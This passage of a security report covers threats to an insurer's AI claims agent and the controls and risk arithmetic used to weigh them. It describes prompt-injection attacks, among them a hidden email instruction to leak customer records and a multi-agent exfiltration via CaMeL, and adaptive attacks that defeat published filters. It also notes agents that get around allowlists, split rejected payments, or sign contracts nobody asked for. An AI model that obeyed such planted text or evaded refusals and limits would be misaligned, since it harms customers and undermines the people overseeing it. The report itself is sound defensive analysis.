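| 1. A hostile email makes the agent send out customer records | A, B, D | Hidden text tells the agent to look up other customers and include their details in its reply | OWASP: prompt injection, agent goal hijack |
| 2. An impostor collects a customer's payment | A, C | Someone who knows a claim number writes in the customer's name and gives a new bank account | STRIDE: spoofing |
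| 3. A claimant avoids human review by splitting a claim | A, C | A false claim for $20,000 arrives as five claims for $4,000 | A claims handler who asks what the $5,000 limit applies to |
| 4. The agent promises cover that the policy excludes | D | The model gets the terms wrong, and the claimant relies on its answer | OWASP: misinformation |
| 5. The agent settles a claim from the wrong record | B, C | The lookup fails, so the agent finds a customer with a similar name and carries on | OWASP: excessive agency |
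| 6. A tampered software package steals the agent's access keys | B, C | An attacker uses the keys to read records and approve payments directly | OWASP: supply-chain risks; STRIDE: tampering |

In the first threat, an email might report a burst pipe and also contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the agent to look up all customers in a certain postcode and list them in its reply "for verification". The email crosses boundary A like any other. At boundary B, the database returns the records because the agent's account has permission to read every record. At boundary D, the mail server sends the reply to the sender's address. Every part except the model has worked as designed. The attack needs all three crossings, so the insurer could stop it, or reduce the loss, at any of them.

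The fourth and fifth threats can occur without an attacker. The Air Canada case is a precedent for the fourth. For the fifth, the team imagined how the agent might behave when it could not finish its task in the normal way.

The third threat would be hard to find using any of the lists, because the weakness is in the insurer's own rule, which limits each payment but not the total for one customer or one event. The claimant can exploit it without breaking into anything or hiding instructions.

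The team also considered a flood of long emails that would run up the model's bill or stop the service. It left this threat out of the table because claims staff could answer by hand for several days. It recorded the reason so that a later reviewer would not mistake the omission for an oversight.

### The assumptions behind the table

The six threats depend on three things that the team has taken for granted:

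- The payment system itself refuses any approval above $5,000. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, a hostile email could talk the agent out of it, and the possible loss from the second and sixth threats would be much larger.
- The model's provider does not keep the insurer's prompts or let anyone else read them. If it does, the connection to the provider becomes a fifth trust boundary, with customers' medical notes crossing it all day.
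- Neither the agent nor anyone holding its keys can alter the logs. Otherwise the insurer might never learn which records had left.

An engineer can check the limit in a few minutes by sending an approval for $5,001 to a test copy of the payment system. The engineer can check the logs by trying to delete an entry with the agent's account. The insurer can't inspect the provider's computers, so for the prompts it has to rely on the contract and whatever audit reports the provider will share.

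## Which designs and controls limit the damage?

The insurer's claims agent reads strangers' emails, can open every customer's record and approves payments, so one hostile email could do a lot of harm. Some controls are meant to recognise the attack, such as filters that scan incoming text, extra instructions in the prompt, and training the model to ignore planted orders. Others limit what the agent can do after it has been deceived or has made a mistake, such as permissions, isolation, fixed workflows and approval by a person.

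Limits on what an agent can do mostly work however an attack is worded, whereas detection depends on the wording. If the agent's account can open only one customer's record, a malicious email cannot make it send out a thousand records. Limits also help when the agent makes a mistake without being attacked, such as settling a claim from the wrong record.

### How well do filters and training hold up?

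Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a test environment in which an agent does everyday tasks while some of the text it reads contains planted instructions. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks cover banking, Slack messages, travel and office work, according to *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026). Testers measure the attack success rate and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes while under attack. They need both figures because an agent could block every attack by refusing to do anything.

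AgentDojo's designers called their attacks relatively simple and expected others to add better ones. Many developers still tested their defences only against fixed sets of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, simulated four kinds of attacker. Each one tried an attack, looked at the result and used it to improve the next attempt:

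- A gradient attack used the model's weights to calculate which changes to the text would help.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful ones.
- A search attack had a language model rewrite the most successful attacks so far.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest to break the defences.

The table gives the results for eight defences against prompt injection. The rates come from the automated attacks.

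| Defence | How it tries to stop an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the outside text, or repeat the user's request after it | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

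AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The team also broke the other four defences, two of which mainly protect against users who want harmful content. On a selected set of cases, the automated search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

These rates describe a worst case. The simulated attackers had plenty of computing power, and the search attack on the filters had access to each filter's confidence scores, which a stranger emailing the insurer would not have. The rates also come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

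*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models against an attacker that adapted its attacks on a small budget, learning only whether each attempt had worked. PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Five defences had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on that agent, and the adaptive attacker made progress against all of them except Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls.

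The insurer's claims agent answers every email, so the attacker might get this kind of feedback just by emailing it. The insurer could slow the attacker down by limiting how many automatic replies one sender or one claim can receive in a day.

Nasr and colleagues found that adding more filters did not solve the problem, but that filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. The insurer could therefore put a filter on its claims mailbox and send suspicious emails to staff, but it should set the agent's permissions as if the filter were not there.

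Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content the agent read determine its action. A request such as "deal with this email" lets the sender of the email decide what the agent does, whereas with "pay $50 to this account" the user specifies the action. The claims agent's job is closer to dealing with an email, so its designers need to define in advance which actions it can take.

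### How CaMeL keeps the plan away from the data

One way to fix the agent's actions is to split it between two models, as Willison proposed. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools but never reads outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues turned this idea into a working system, CaMeL, in 2025.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of this design. Suppose a claims handler asks an assistant built this way to summarise claim 4471 and email the summary to the insurer's assessor.

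1. The privileged model receives the handler's request and a description of the tools. It does not receive the claim.
2. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
claim = read_claim(4471)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this claim", claim)
send_email(to=assessor, body=summary)
```

3. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the claim and stores it under the name "claim", without showing it to the privileged model.
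4. The quarantined model reads the claim and writes the summary. It may obey an instruction hidden in the claim, but it can only produce text.
5. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the email, it checks the insurer's rules, which might forbid sending medical notes to anyone who has no right to read them.

A hidden instruction can falsify the summary, but it cannot add a fourth line to the program. Security specialists call this control-flow integrity. If the program contains choices, outside text can still influence which one the software takes. For example, if the program includes "if the claim is valid, pay it", a malicious claim may cause the quarantined model to label it valid.

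On AgentDojo, according to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL is much more secure than Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching or switching off the tools a task does not need, and it reduces usefulness comparatively little. Its design is also a stronger reason than a test score to trust its protection of the plan, because the privileged model never reads the attacker's text and so cannot be persuaded by better wording.

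The protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated two others, one that searched a database and one that sent messages. All three used CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent treated the database's text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and sent the data to the outside address as well as to Julie.

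To prevent this, the researchers made the agents pass instructions and outside data through separate channels. In a version of AgentDojo extended to several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The last two figures are close, but an attacker who knew about the gap in the per-agent defense could target it. The extra protection made the agents less useful, although the loss was modest for the strongest models. Shumailov, who co-wrote the paper, also helped design CaMeL, so independent tests would be valuable.

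The team ran its agents without rules on where data could go. A simple list of permitted recipients in the email tool would have stopped the message to the outsider, whatever the messaging agent had planned.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python, because features of the language make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow. CaMeL also cannot easily handle work in which each finding determines the next step, because its privileged model has to plan without seeing the material.

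### Six patterns for building an agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security while they depend on current kinds of language model. Their paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, therefore asks what an agent can do safely if its designers restrict it. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

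| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request the designers did not foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Changing the plan in light of what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Tasks that require comparing documents in detail |
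| Dual model | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined one reads | Plans that respond to the content |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Tasks too unpredictable to program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words once it has turned them into a query | Replies that take account of how the user put the question |

The patterns give different amounts of protection. If an assistant plans to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss, a hidden instruction in the calendar cannot add another recipient to the plan, but it can change the text of the email. Even a short list of permitted actions can allow too much. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may only find and move files, which an attacker could still use to find confidential files and move them to a public network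 drive.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" works through ten applications. For a tool that screens CVs, it suggests the map-reduce and dual-model patterns. In a map-reduce design, a hidden instruction in one candidate's CV could improve that candidate's score but could not affect how the tool reads the other CVs.

The insurer can combine patterns. Its engineers could write the fixed steps themselves, since every claim goes through much the same process: find the claim, read the email, check the cover, draft a reply and propose a payment. A quarantined model would read the email and fill in a form with the type of loss, the date and the amount. Software would reject a form with anything else in it. The agent would lose the ability to improvise when an email is unusual, so staff would have to handle more of those emails.

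### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test for a design. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta but widened the last property, so an agent that can delete files has it even if it cannot send anything out.

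| What the agent keeps | What it gives up | Meta's example |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text and private data | Acting freely | A travel assistant asks the user before it books or pays |
| Outside text and free action | Private data and sensitive systems | A research assistant uses a browser without the user's logins |
| Private data and free action | Outside text | A coding agent reads only material from approved authors |

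The claims agent has all three properties, so under the rule it needs supervision or a narrower set of tasks. The insurer could limit the agent to reading emails and drafting replies, without sending anything, and have ordinary software make the payments.

The rule is easy to remember and apply at a design meeting, but Meta points out that it does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive permissions. Meta also notes that a design can follow the rule and still fail when a user approves a warning without reading it. Checking that text or code comes from an approved author is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an attacker who takes over a trusted supplier's account, as happened to LiteLLM, can pass the check.

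### Giving an agent its own identity

Limits on access work only if the database and the payment system can tell which person or agent is making a request. Many companies let an agent use an employee's account, which is quick to set up but gives the agent all of the employee's access. The NIST staff post *Back to the Future* warns that this practice makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, because the logs don't show whether the employee or the agent took an action.

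NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has proposed a project on the problem. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from February, list five areas to explore:

- identifying agents, so that systems can distinguish them from people;
- authorising them, which means deciding what each one may do;
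- delegation, which links an agent to the person it acts for;
- logging its actions under its own identity;
- tracking where its prompts and data came from.

NCCoE wants to build on existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. Its paper raises the question of how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do, but does not yet answer it. The centre has published a summary of the comments and is reviewing feedback as it arrives, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Respondents to a separate NIST consultation widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026).

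Companies can already replace permanent access keys with short-lived ones. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends creating a token (a digital pass) for each task and exchanging it for narrower tokens, each valid for one resource and a short time. For the claims agent, software could match an incoming email to a claim and issue a token that opens only that customer's record for ten minutes. If the agent then followed the hostile email and requested the records of everyone in a postcode, the database would refuse. The software has to choose the record by the claim number and the sender's address, because an attacker could influence the model's choice.

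A pass that expires quickly limits the damage if it is stolen, but an attacker's software can still copy a lot of data in ten minutes. During an incident, the insurer also has to both stop the task and cancel its passes. OpenAI notes that stopping a task may leave its passes valid, and that cancelling a pass does not stop work already in progress.

An agent can stay within its permissions and still take the wrong action. In an example from OpenAI's guide for its customers, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. The payment system could catch this by accepting only payments that match an approved invoice. The guide advises putting each control close to the effect it limits. OpenAI sells agents, but this advice applies to any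 vendor's agent.

### Access rights when the system retrieves documents

When an AI assistant searches company files, the search software should check the employee's current rights to each document before adding its text to the prompt. Instructing the model "do not reveal salaries to junior staff" is no substitute, because the model would already have the salaries and a clever question may get them out.

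The permission check is easy to get wrong. To make searches fast, developers copy documents into an index, and the index may keep an old version of the permissions. An employee who moved from personnel to sales last month might still get personnel files. Checking the original system every time is safer, but it makes answers slower.

An AI system's answer that combines several sources can reveal confidential information even when the employee has permission to read each source. For example, a travel calendar and a list of legal advisers may together reveal a planned takeover. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should classify such an answer, but their project does not cover systems that only retrieve documents, so companies should not wait for it to solve this problem.

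### Sandboxes and lists of permitted addresses

Sandboxes can restrict an agent's files, programs and network connections, and they matter most for agents that run code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that analyses company databases with Python programs it writes itself. Running these programs in a sandbox protects the production systems without making the agent less useful. The agent could still leak data through its charts and answers, because these have to leave the sandbox.

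OpenAI warns that an agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, does not provide isolation by itself. Buyers sometimes mistake the harness for a sandbox, so the architect should ask what prevents a program started by the agent from reading the rest of the machine.

An outbound allowlist lists the network addresses a system may connect to and blocks all others. The insurer's agent needs to connect only to the model's provider, the customer database, the payment system and the mail server. If a tampered software package tried to send stolen keys to an attacker's server, the network would block the connection.

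Attackers and agents have both got around such lists by using services the lists allowed. EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft Teams service, and OpenAI's agents used their package server. Each entry therefore needs a check for services that can pass data on. An agent that may email anyone, for example, can send data out however strict the rest of the list is, so *Operationalizing CaMeL* also recommends checking individual tool calls.

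### Signed models and protected weights

A company that downloads a model should check that it is authentic. With model signing, the maker computes a hash of the model's files and signs it with a secret key. The company's software checks the signature before loading the model and rejects files changed since signing. A valid signature does not show that the training data was clean and, as with LiteLLM, it does not rule out a malicious release.

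Protecting the weights matters to a company that trains or fine-tunes models. The insurer rents its model, so the provider has to guard the original weights. If the insurer fine-tuned a model on old claims, the new weights might contain memorised details about customers, so it should protect those weights like the claims themselves. Only the service that runs the model and the one that deploys new versions need to read the weights, so access can be restricted to those two. Large models fill many gigabytes, so an alarm and a limit on how much data can leave the server may also give staff time to stop a theft. Neither measure stops an outsider from building a rough copy of the model through ordinary queries.

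### When does human approval work?

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions seems to address most of the remaining problems, though it becomes less reliable as people get used to approving. It can stop an agent's mistakes as well as attacks, and companies need no new technology for it.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between their least and most experienced stages, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, though the changes they reviewed had not become smaller. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so a general drop in standards does not explain the result. Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to arrive. The delay and the drop in comments fit better with reviewers having too much to review,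 though some may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually good.

Reports of damage also suggest that user approval often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Because the paper examined only reports of harm, it does not show how often careful approval prevented it.

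Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping checks when short of time. Attackers can exploit this habit, which NIST compares to a known attack on login systems in which an intruder sends repeated confirmation requests until the tired user accepts one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

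Even an attentive reviewer can't catch hidden data in an action they are asked to approve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an email draft with confidential data hidden in invisible characters. Approval can also come too late. If the agent has already read a customer's medical notes, blocking its email does not undo the reading.

The number of requests is the easiest thing to change. Suppose the claims agent proposes 400 payments a day and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking them all would take more than 13 hours of staff time a day, and the reviewers would probably start to skim. If software sent them only the 20 payments that involved new bank details or an unusual amount, the checks would take 40 minutes. In its response to a NIST consultation, which the *Singapore Consensus* cites, Microsoft similarly argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person.

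*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests sorting actions into those that run automatically, those that need approval and those that are never allowed. It also recommends making mistakes reversible, so that reviewers don't have to catch them all in advance. The insurer could hold each payment for 24 hours, during which staff can cancel it. In the same research, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. Many teams would therefore struggle to find the mistakes they wanted to reverse.

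Reviewers also need enough information to judge a request. If they see only "Approve payment for claim 4471?", they may approve it by reflex. A better request would show the amount, the account, whether the account is new, and whether the insurer can recover the money. For new bank details, the reviewer should phone the customer on the number already in the file, because everything in the email may come from the impostor.

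*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several ways to keep reviewers alert. The insurer could plant a few false claims among the real ones each week and count how many the reviewers catch. This is especially useful because it gives the insurer its own figure for how well approval works. The insurer could also rotate people between tasks and bar anyone who benefits from fast payments from approving them.

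*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents tend to look for another way after a refusal. If a reviewer rejects a payment of $4,000, for example, the agent might propose two of $2,000. The payment system should therefore record the refusal against the claim and block further payments on it until a person reopens the claim.

### The claims agent with limits in place

The table applies these controls to the six threats the insurer's team found. It also includes the theft of a fine-tuned model, in case the insurer later trains one. Most of the controls are ordinary software outside the model.

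| Threat | Control | What can still go wrong | Cost to usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile email makes the agent send out customer records | A short-lived pass for one record, and replies only to the address on file | An attacker who controls a customer's mailbox gets that customer's data | Staff handle claims that involve several customers |
| An impostor collects a customer's payment | Staff phone the customer before accepting new bank details | The impostor has also taken over the phone number | Some honest customers wait a day longer |
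| A claimant splits a claim to avoid review | The payment system adds up all payments for one customer and event | Several people file claims together | More claims go to staff |
| The agent promises cover that the policy excludes | Approved wording for every statement about cover | The model picks the wrong paragraph | Replies are less personal |
| The agent settles a claim from the wrong record | Software checks that the claim number and customer match, and sends failures to staff | The record itself contains a mistake | The agent finishes fewer claims alone |
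| A tampered package steals access keys | Fixed and signed versions, short-lived keys and an outbound allowlist | The tampered version has a genuine signature and uses the keys before they expire | Updates take longer |
| An outsider copies a fine-tuned model | Few accounts can read the weights, and an alarm sounds on large transfers | An insider copies it, or an outsider imitates it through queries | Engineers find faults more slowly |

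## How is AI risk estimated and turned into a mitigation plan?

Every control for the claims agent takes money or staff time or makes the agent less useful, so the insurer may not be able to adopt them all. To choose between them, it has to estimate how often each threat would cause a loss, how large the loss would be, and how much each control would change those figures. Two general guides to information security risk cover this work: NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) and ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC 27005, 2022).

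### The steps the two guides share

The guides use different names for much the same sequence.

| SP 800-30 | ISO/IEC 27005 | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare: settle the purpose, scope, assumptions and sources | Establish the context and the criteria for acceptable risk | Decides to estimate losses in dollars over one year, and sets a limit |
| Identify threats and weaknesses | Identify the risks and their owners | Records that a hostile email could make the agent send out customer records, and names the head of claims as owner |
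| Determine likelihood, impact and risk | Assess consequences and likelihood, then the level of risk | Estimates the number of hostile emails, the share that succeed and the loss from each |
| Communicate the results | Compare the results with the criteria and rank the risks | Shows executives which risks exceed the limit |
| Maintain the assessment | Monitor and review | Repeats the estimate when the model or its tools change |

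ISO/IEC 27005 also covers risk treatment, following the steps in ISO/IEC 27001, while SP 800-30 concentrates on the assessment.

NIST splits likelihood into the chance that someone starts an attack and the chance that the attack does harm. The split suits AI systems because the two figures come from different sources. The insurer can estimate the number of hostile emails from its mailbox, but it has to test the agent to learn how many would succeed. Each figure also needs a unit, because a 1% chance per email is very different from a 1% chance per year.

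A team can start a risk assessment with threats, weaknesses or what it could lose. NIST warns that the choice of starting point can cause a team to miss some risks, and suggests a second pass from a different one. The insurer's team started with threats at each trust boundary. For its second pass, it could ask which single action by the agent would cause the largest loss and work backwards from there.

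### Colours or money?

Many organisations rate a risk's likelihood and impact as low, medium or high, then look up the pair in a risk matrix, a coloured grid with green for minor risks and red for serious ones. Julian Talbot (2018) acknowledges the limits of these matrices but defends them because they give a workshop quick results and prompt discussion that can be more useful than the rating itself.

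The grid ranks risks but gives no amount of money to compare with the price of a control. Some companies replace the words with scores from 1 to 5 and multiply them. The result looks more exact, but an impact of 4 need not cost twice as much as an impact of 2, so a risk that scores 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as one that scores 4.

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) expresses risk in money. The Open Group, an industry standards body, publishes a version called Open FAIR. The method breaks a risk into parts that people can estimate separately. In its simplest form:

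Expected annual loss = attempts per year × share that succeed × average loss per success

FAIR also separates primary losses, such as the cost of investigating a leak, from secondary losses, which arise when others react to the leak, such as when customers leave or a regulator imposes a fine. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, warn that leaving out secondary losses understates the risk and can lead an organisation to choose the wrong response.

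### How a matrix can reverse two risks

Cox (2008) objected in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that little rigorous research had tested whether risk matrices improve decisions, although national and international standards had encouraged their use. He also showed that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), a paper by developers of a rival quantitative tool, repeats his example of two fuel-leak hazards that a matrix misranks.

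Suppose a company counts less than one event a year as low likelihood and one to ten as medium, and any loss between $10,000 and $100,000 as a medium impact. In its risk grid, a medium impact is a medium risk if the likelihood is medium and a low risk if the likelihood is low.

| Risk | Events per year | Loss per event | Rating | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | $11,000 | Medium | $12,100 |
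| B | 0.9 | $95,000 | Low | $85,500 |

The company would deal with risk A first, although risk B costs it seven times as much. Risk A's likelihood is only slightly higher than risk B's but falls in a higher band, and the two losses fall in the same band even though risk B's is almost nine times as large.

Moving the line would fix this pair and create the same problem for another. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's result on when a matrix can agree with the underlying figures. Part of the reasoning is that when two cells share an edge, risks on either side of it can be nearly equal on one factor and differ by up to a whole band on the other, so some pairs will always be ranked in the wrong order. A designer who wants every red risk to be worse than every green one must therefore at least keep red and green cells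 from sharing an edge.

Defenders of matrices reply that companies rarely have the data for anything better. This objection is serious for AI, because an insurer that has used its claims agent for only a year has hardly any losses to count. A figure such as $85,500 looks like a measurement even if someone guessed both inputs. NIST's guide similarly says that numbers are much less rigorous when subjective judgements or very uncertain values are hidden in them.

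Quinn and colleagues prefer quantitative methods but accept that these are not always possible. They acknowledge contributions from a committee of the FAIR Institute, which promotes one such method, FAIR, so their preference is not entirely independent of the method's supporters.

Scarce data is a good reason to avoid a single precise figure, but not a reason to prefer the matrix. Someone who rates a likelihood as "low" in the example has already guessed that the event happens less than once a year. Writing the guess down as a range lets a colleague challenge it and shows how uncertain it is. A matrix is still useful for a first sort of several hundred risks, but to choose between two controls with known prices, the insurer also needs to express the risk in money.

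### What hostile emails could cost

The figures for the claims agent here are illustrative. Suppose the insurer expects 200 hostile emails a year, each meant to make the agent send out customer records, and 1% of them succeed. Each success costs $150,000, made up of $40,000 for the investigation, $20,000 to notify customers, $60,000 in legal claims and $30,000 in lost business.

The insurer should then expect two successes and a loss of $300,000 a year. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

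The 87% figure is based on the assumption that each email succeeds or fails independently. But an attacker who finds wording that works may quickly send it again. Successes would then come in clusters, so more years would pass without losses and some years would be much worse, even if the yearly average stayed at two.

People also make predictable mistakes when they estimate such inputs. Quinn and colleagues list overconfidence, groupthink, following trends and availability bias, the tendency to focus on events that come to mind easily. A team that has just read about the Hugging Face breach may overestimate the risk of runaway agents and forget about false bank details. The insurer can reduce groupthink by asking each person for an estimate before the group discussion.

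### A filter or an outbound restriction?

The insurer is considering two controls. A filter on incoming email costs $40,000 a year and stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. An outbound restriction costs $80,000 a year and lets the agent reply only to the address on file for each claim. This cuts the loss from each successful attack to $15,000 but does not prevent attacks from succeeding.

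| Choice | Successes per year | Loss per success | Expected annual loss | Cost of controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new control | 2 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Filter that stops 90% | 0.2 | $150,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| Outbound restriction | 2 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 | $110,000 |
| Filter that stops 10% | 1.8 | $150,000 | $270,000 | $40,000 | $310,000 |
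| Restriction and 90% filter | 0.2 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $120,000 | $123,000 |

Each control leaves an expected annual loss of $30,000, and the filter is $40,000 cheaper. But its advantage depends on attackers continuing to send emails it recognises. If they adapt and the filter stops only 10% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, it saves $30,000 but costs $40,000, and the insurer would be better off without it.

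The filter has to stop about 13% of otherwise successful attacks to pay for itself, and about 77% to cost less overall than the outbound restriction. Adaptive attackers have beaten most of the published filters that researchers tested, so a supplier's test with old attacks is not enough reason for the insurer to assume 77%. The outbound restriction does not depend on how the email is worded.

The order in which the insurer buys controls also affects their value. Once the restriction is in place, $30,000 of expected loss remains, and the good filter would save only $27,000 of it. The filter would no longer justify its price for this threat alone, although it might if it also reduced losses from other threats. A supplier who quotes the full $270,000 saving assumes that the insurer has no other controls.

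Attackers may also respond to the restriction, which NIST calls threat shifting. An attacker who meets a safeguard may wait, add resources, change the method or choose another target. Someone who can no longer make the agent write to an outside address might break into a customer's mailbox or impersonate the customer to collect a payment. The insurer should re-estimate the impostor threat when it introduces the restriction, rather than simply record a saving of $270,000.

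### Ranges and simulation

The insurer does not know that exactly 1% of hostile emails succeed, so it could more honestly estimate 100 to 400 such emails a year, a success rate of 0.5% to 2%, and a loss of $50,000 to $450,000 per success. Multiplying the lowest values gives an expected loss of $25,000 a year, and multiplying the highest gives $3.6 million.

That range is too wide to be much help, and its ends are unlikely, because all three inputs would have to be at their extremes together. A Monte Carlo simulation shows how likely the combinations are:

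1. The team gives each input a range and says which values within it are more likely.
2. Software draws a random value for each input and calculates the loss for one imaginary year.
3. It repeats this thousands of times.
4. It counts the share of years in which the loss exceeded each amount.

The results can be plotted as a loss exceedance curve. In an invented example from Quinn and colleagues, the curve gives an organisation about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. An executive can compare this figure with what the organisation can afford, which is hard to do with a yellow square on a risk matrix.

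A simulation can't correct a bad range, however many times it runs. Its results can also be misleading if the software draws each input independently when the inputs are linked. For example, news of a successful attack on the claims agent might attract more attackers, so a high success rate and a high number of emails would tend to occur in the same year.

The insurer may not need a precise estimate to decide. The restriction cuts each loss by 90% and costs $80,000, so it pays for itself if the expected annual loss without it is above about $89,000. The choice is the same whether the true figure is $300,000 or $600,000. If the range lies mostly above $89,000, more research into the inputs would be a poor use of money. If the range includes substantial portions on both sides of that amount, the insurer should first study whichever input affects the result most.

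Experience will narrow the ranges slowly. Suppose 100 hostile emails arrive in six months and none succeeds. The chance of this is 37% if the true success rate is 1%, and 82% if it is 0.2%. The result therefore favours the lower rate by only about two to one, and the evidence is even weaker if the insurer might have missed a leak. Bayesian analysis, one of the techniques Quinn and colleagues include, is a formal way to update an estimate with evidence like this.

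### What an average hides

The good filter and the restriction both leave an expected loss of $30,000, but the losses would vary differently from year to year. With the filter, the insurer has about an 82% chance of losing nothing in a year and an 18% chance of losing at least $150,000. With the restriction, it would probably have a small loss every year, and its losses would reach $150,000 only if ten attacks succeeded. A company with little cash might pay extra for the restriction even if it trusted the filter.

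The $150,000 per success is itself an average. Suppose that 95% of successful attacks expose a few records and cost $50,000, while 5% expose a large part of the database and cost $2.05 million. The average is still $150,000 and the expected annual loss is still $300,000. But the chances are as follows:

| Loss in one year | Chance |
|---|---|
| $50,000 or more | 87% |
| $100,000 or more | 61% |
| $250,000 or more | 13% |
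| $2 million or more | 9.5% |
| $4 million or more | 0.5% |

Over five years, the insurer has a 39% chance of at least one loss above $2 million. In about nine years out of ten, though, it has no large loss, and its losses in those years average around $95,000. Managers who judge the risk by recent experience would therefore conclude that the $300,000 estimate was far too high.

The good filter reduces the yearly chance of such a loss from 9.5% to about 1%, and the weak filter only to about 9%. The restriction removes that chance if it limits every loss to $15,000. The insurer should test this assumption especially carefully when assessing rare large losses, because a forgotten setting that lets the agent send attachments through another service could leave the $2 million loss possible.

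### One model in many systems

Estimates for separate systems can also mislead when the systems share a model. Suppose the insurer runs ten AI agents, each with a 10% chance per year of a failure that costs $500,000. The table compares two extreme cases.

| | Agents fail independently | All ten fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Chance of any loss | 65% | 10% |
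| Chance of losing $2.5 million or more | 0.2% | 10% |

The average loss is the same in both cases, because expected losses add up whether or not the failures are linked. A finance director who sees only the $500,000 total cannot tell whether a $5 million loss is almost impossible or likely about once a decade.

Most companies fall somewhere between the two. Agents with the same model can fail together when the provider has an outage, when an update changes how the model behaves, or when an attacker finds wording that works on all of them. Shared controls can also make agents fail together. NIST warns that a control used by many systems can become a single point of failure, as a single filter in front of all ten agents would.

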